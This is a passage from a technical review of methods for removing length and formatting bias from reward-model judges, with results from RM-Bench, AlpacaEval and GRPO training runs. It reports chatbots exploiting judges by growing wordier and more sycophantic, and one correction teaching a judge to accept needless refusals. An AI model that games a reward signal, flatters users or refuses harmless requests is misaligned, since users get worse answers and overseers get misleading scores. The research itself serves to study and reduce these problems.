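With β fixed, correcting for length changes the shift in confidence by −ar/β. This change is zero if length and confidence are uncorrelated in the starting chatbot's answers, and small if the judge hardly rewarded length before the correction or if a large β keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. Movement towards real quality doesn't count as substitution.

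Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Users had judged all these posters to be at fault. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so penalising length could encourage sycophancy. But when the researchers asked the models for only a verdict, they found no reliable link with length, and the length penalty in their training experiment had no significant effect on sycophancy.

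When developers use a judge to choose the best of several answers, removing length from its score can strengthen selection for other surface features, even those uncorrelated with length. This happens because a top-scoring answer always wins, however little the scores vary. Suppose length and confidence are uncorrelated and the judge weights them equally. The best of eight answers will average about 1.0 standard deviations above the mean on each. If the developers remove length from the score, selection will depend on confidence alone, and the best answer will average about 1.42 standard deviations above the mean in confidence. GRPO may behave similarly because it usually divides rewards by their spread within each group of answers.

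### Subtracting a fitted length effect

The simplest correction treats each score as a corrected score plus the value of a curve that depends only on the answer's length. Developers estimate the curve from the judge's own scores using locally weighted regression. To find the curve's value at 1,500 characters, for example, they fit a line to the scores of answers of about that length, giving the most weight to those closest to 1,500. They then subtract the curve's value at each answer's length from that answer's score.

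Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, applied this to a judge called FsfairX. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1% on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. It fell from 88.4% to 59.6% on the easy pairs, where the right answer has the more elaborate style, because the judge had started to score plainer answers higher.

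One possible reason is that the curve pools answers to different prompts, whereas a judge has to compare answers to the same prompt. The covariance between length and score has two parts:

pooled = average within prompts + between the prompts' averages.

If the correction makes the pooled covariance between length and score zero, the part within prompts must be equal and opposite to the part between prompts. The part within prompts will be zero only if prompts that call for longer answers don't also tend to get higher or lower scores.

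Lamparth and colleagues found this discrepancy when they re-tested the method on five judges. On the general prompts in AlpacaEval, the average size of the pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037, an apparent success. Within prompts, however, the four most advanced judges now favoured shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before the correction. On school mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers. When the corrected judges were used to choose the best of several answers, the win rate on AlpacaEval fell for two judges and rose for two others. Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points for one judge.

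Shinoda and colleagues also used FsfairX to train chatbots. It picked the best and worst of five answers to each of 60,000 prompts, and they trained Llama 3 8B on those choices with DPO. Correcting the judge cut the average answer from 2,368 characters to 1,929, slightly below the original chatbot's 1,968. The win rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 49.7% to 47.1%, but the length-adjusted win rate rose from 37.8% to 43.1%. Whether the correction helped therefore depends on whether answers should get any credit for the extra length.

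According to Fein and colleagues, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) observed that attempts to separate length from quality often overcorrect and lead to worse results downstream. Their paper, *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, instead lets the weight on length depend on the context. For example, a request for a history of the Thirty Years' War calls for a longer answer than a question about whether it ended in 1648. Applying the same length correction to both prompts can be right on average but wrong for each of them.

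### Balancing the training data

ADEM's developers resampled replies to break the link between length and rating, and Singhal and colleagues deleted pairs of answers until the longer and shorter ones won equally often. Balancing the data this way looks safer than subtracting the effect of length from the scores, but it can also overcorrect if length correlates with another feature that the judge can detect.

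In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answer pairs, exactly one answer in each pair has a list. The longer answer wins in 600 pairs, so the developers delete a third of those 600 pairs at random.

| Which answer has the list | Longer answer won | Shorter answer won | Longer answer won, after deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The longer one | 450 | 200 | 300 |
| The shorter one | 150 | 200 | 100 |

After balancing, long and short answers win 400 pairs each. A Bradley–Terry judge fitted to the original pairs would add 0.55 to the score for a list and 0.26 for being the longer answer. Fitted to the balanced pairs, it would still add 0.55 for a list but would subtract 0.14 for being longer. Long answers have lists more often in this sample, so the judge has to penalize length to offset the points they gain from lists and match their 50% win rate. Something similar may explain why several newer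 judges penalized wordy solutions in Fein and colleagues' mathematics test.

Other methods add pairs instead of deleting them. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu and colleagues retrained five judges using RRM, which builds extra pairs from answers already in the data. The judges' average accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs rose from 52.5% to 56.8%. Liu and colleagues report no results for easy pairs and did not train chatbots against the retrained judges. Singhal and colleagues trained chatbots against their own balanced judges, and the results varied a good deal between datasets.

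### Removing a direction from the judge's activations

A typical reward model turns the conversation and answer into a vector **h** and computes its score as **w**ᵀ**h** plus a constant. Fein and colleagues look for a direction in the space of these vectors that represents wordiness. They average the vectors of wordy correct answers, subtract the average for concise correct answers to the same questions, and scale the result to a length of 1. With **p** for this direction, the corrected vector is **h** − (**p**ᵀ**h**)**p**, and the score becomes

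**w**ᵀ**h** − (**w**ᵀ**p**)(**p**ᵀ**h**).

This correction also subtracts a fixed multiple of a feature, but the feature is the judge's internal measure of wordiness instead of a character count. The argument about substitution therefore applies to it too.

The researchers tested the method on the school mathematics problems described earlier. A judge should prefer the correct solution to an incorrect one equally often whether the correct one is concise or wordy. Removing the direction narrowed the gap in accuracy between concise and wordy correct solutions, both for the older judge that favoured wordy solutions and for the newer ones that penalized them, without lowering accuracy on the concise solutions.

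The comparison with the concise solutions is essential because it shows that the older judge favored long answers. The judge looked accurate when the correct solution was wordy but did no better than chance when it was concise. Mathematics suits this test unusually well because extra words can't make a correct solution more correct.

The method also reduced the judges' dislike of hedging, but it did little to reduce sycophancy or a preference for the styles of particular language models. Fein and colleagues tested it on fixed pairs of answers. In a later paper, Lamparth and Fein, who had both worked on the first, used it to choose the best of several answers. Quality still improved with four of the five judges.

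### Switching off formatting features

A direction such as **p** can mix wordiness with other things. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network meant to separate them. It converts a model's activations into a long list of features, nearly all zero for any given text, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Individual features often correspond to something recognizable, such as a heading marker.

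Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used existing autoencoders in *SteerRM* to find features that respond to Markdown formatting. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown and then remove the markup without changing the words. They kept the ten features with the largest and most consistent increases in activity in the formatted versions. When the judge scores a new answer, SteerRM sets those ten features to zero and passes the reconstructed activations on to the rest of the network. The best candidates were mostly in the first few layers, where a model processes the surface of the text.

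SteerRM raised accuracy on the hard pairs by an average of 7.3 points across six judges. The judge that improved most gained 10.3 points on hard pairs and lost 5.5 on easy ones. This tradeoff was milder than the one from applying the fitted length curve to FsfairX, partly because SteerRM targets only formatting. The two versions it compared when searching for features had the same words, so the features it found had little to do with length. These results come from fixed pairs.

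Shinoda and colleagues propose a related method that sets selected neurons to their median values. It avoids the trade-off mostly because it has little effect. Accuracy on hard pairs rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for one judge and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for the other.

### Reweighting training examples

The last method leaves the training pairs as they are but changes how much each one counts. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues first train a judge in the ordinary way, here from Google's Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 pairs. They then sample many slightly altered versions of it and measure how a training pair's loss varies together with the loss on RM-Bench. For pair *j* and benchmark part *i*, they compute

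χᵢⱼ = −Cov(loss on part i, loss on pair j − average training loss).

A positive value means that giving the pair more weight would raise the loss on that part of the benchmark. The researchers choose a target **d** for the change in loss on the easy, normal and hard pairs, and set each weight to

1 + α(χ⁺**d**)ⱼ,

where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ, which gives the smallest reweighting that should produce the target, and α sets the strength. If a weight comes out negative, as about 5% did, they swap the preferred and rejected answers. Finally, they retrain the judge.

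Their main target, (2, −1, −2), deliberately specifies a worse result on easy pairs. In one run, accuracy rose from 42.0% to 54.3% on hard pairs and fell from 87.6% to 74.0% on easy pairs. For comparison, they weighted pairs by the difference in length alone, and that judge scored 72.0% on hard pairs and 46.3% on easy ones.

A rough calculation shows why the 72.0% is misleading. Suppose that, apart from style, the right answer's lead over the wrong one is normally distributed across pairs with an average of *m* and a standard deviation of 1, and that a more elaborate style adds *b* to an answer's score. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, accuracy is Φ(m + b) on easy pairs and Φ(m − b) on hard ones, so

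b = (Φ⁻¹(easy) − Φ⁻¹(hard)) / 2.

A positive *b* means the judge favors elaborate answers over plain ones, and a negative *b* means the reverse. The table also includes the two judges that Shinoda and colleagues corrected with a fitted length curve.

| Judge | Easy | Normal | Hard | *b* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B, uncorrected | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 9B, patterning | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 0.27 |
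| Gemma 2 9B, weighted by length only | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | −0.34 |
| FsfairX, uncorrected | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 0.60 |
| FsfairX, length curve subtracted | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | −0.30 |
| GRM, uncorrected | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 0.61 |
| GRM, length curve subtracted | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 0.04 |

The length-only weights turned a strong preference for elaborate answers into a preference for plain ones about half as strong. The length curve also reversed FsfairX's preference but left GRM almost neutral, so the same correction can overshoot on one judge and work well on another. A judge that always chose the plainer answer would get every hard pair right and every easy pair wrong, so higher accuracy on hard pairs doesn't show that a judge has become better at recognizing right answers.

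Some loss of accuracy on easy pairs is unavoidable, because style helps an uncorrected judge get many of them right. A judge that ignored style but was equally able to recognize right answers would score about the same on all three kinds of pair, roughly 70% in Gemma's case. Accuracy on normal pairs, where the styles match, is the better measure of that ability, and it fell slightly with every correction in the table. The corrections mostly traded accuracy on easy pairs for accuracy on hard ones. Averaged over the three kinds of pair, only GRM's accuracy rose, by about one point.

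Whether that is a good trade depends on how often style and quality go together in the answers the judge will score. On RewardBench 2, patterning lowered accuracy by 1.5 points and the length-only weights lowered it by 9.4. Wang and colleagues used the length-only version to check whether patterning did more than penalize length, and they note that a gentler version might strike a better balance.

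Patterning made the judge less accurate on the easy pairs for RM-Bench's alarming but harmless prompts, where a long helpful answer competes with a short wrong one. Accuracy on these pairs fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, averaged over five runs. The researchers traced much of the drop to 2,112 training pairs whose labels favoured a long helpful answer over a short refusal. Patterning was meant to correct for style, but by giving these pairs little weight or reversing them, it also taught the judge to accept needless refusals. When the researchers restored the pairs' normal weight, accuracy recovered to 83.0% and the gain on hard pairs remained.

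Setting separate targets for each subject area mostly avoided this problem, but the average gain on hard pairs fell from 14.2 points to 10.2, and the loss on RewardBench 2 grew from 1.4 points to 4.3. Both the targets and the main test came from RM-Bench, and Wang and colleagues did not train a chatbot using the corrected judge.

### A test drawn from real votes

RM-Bench's plainer answers are rewrites by a language model. For a more natural test, Liu and colleagues built Arena-StyleConflict from public votes on pairs of chatbot answers. They sampled 1,000 pairs from English single-turn conversations without code. In each pair, the voter preferred the shorter answer, and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much Markdown. On average, five judges agreed with the voters on only 32.8% of the pairs.

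BiasReducer, their own correction, changes only the final weights **w**. It learns a direction **C** for each of seven features, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy, from natural differences between answers and, for most of them, from controlled rewrites. It then replaces **w** with

**w** − λ(**w**ᵀ**C** / **C**ᵀ**C**)**C**.

For each new set of answers, the correction method selects up to four features that seem to influence the scores most, without using data on which answers people preferred. Average agreement with the voters rose to 50.8%, and accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs rose from 52.5% to 60.8%.

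Arena-StyleConflict uses real votes, but the way they were selected makes it as one-sided as RM-Bench's hard pairs. A judge that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%. Either a matching set of votes for the longer answer or RM-Bench's easy pairs would have shown whether BiasReducer overcorrects, but Liu and colleagues report results for neither.

The edit may overcorrect. It multiplies the original link between score and feature by 1 − λ, so the link disappears at λ = 1 and reverses beyond it. For one judge on Arena-StyleConflict, BiasReducer set λ to 1.5 for length, which by itself would turn the reward for length into a penalty half as large. However, the method rejects any edit that lowers accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs by more than two points, which limits the damage.

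Liu and colleagues also trained two small chatbots with GRPO against one of the judges, before and after the correction. Claude Sonnet 5 rated their answers to 100 new prompts.

| Chatbot | Training | Quality (1–10) | Needlessly wordy | Sycophantic | Words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| | Original judge | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| | Corrected judge | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
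| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| | Original judge | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| | Corrected judge | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

The corrected judge prevented most or all of the growth in length without noticeably reducing quality. With 100 prompts, the differences in sycophancy amount to a handful of answers. This test is still closer to what Lamparth and colleagues ask for than a test on fixed pairs, because it measures a second feature in the answers that chatbots learned to write. They also recommend tracking confidence, which rose in their experiment. Claude marked unsupported confidence as well, but the published results don't include it. None of the 30 papers on corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed had measured confidence in a trained chatbot's answers.
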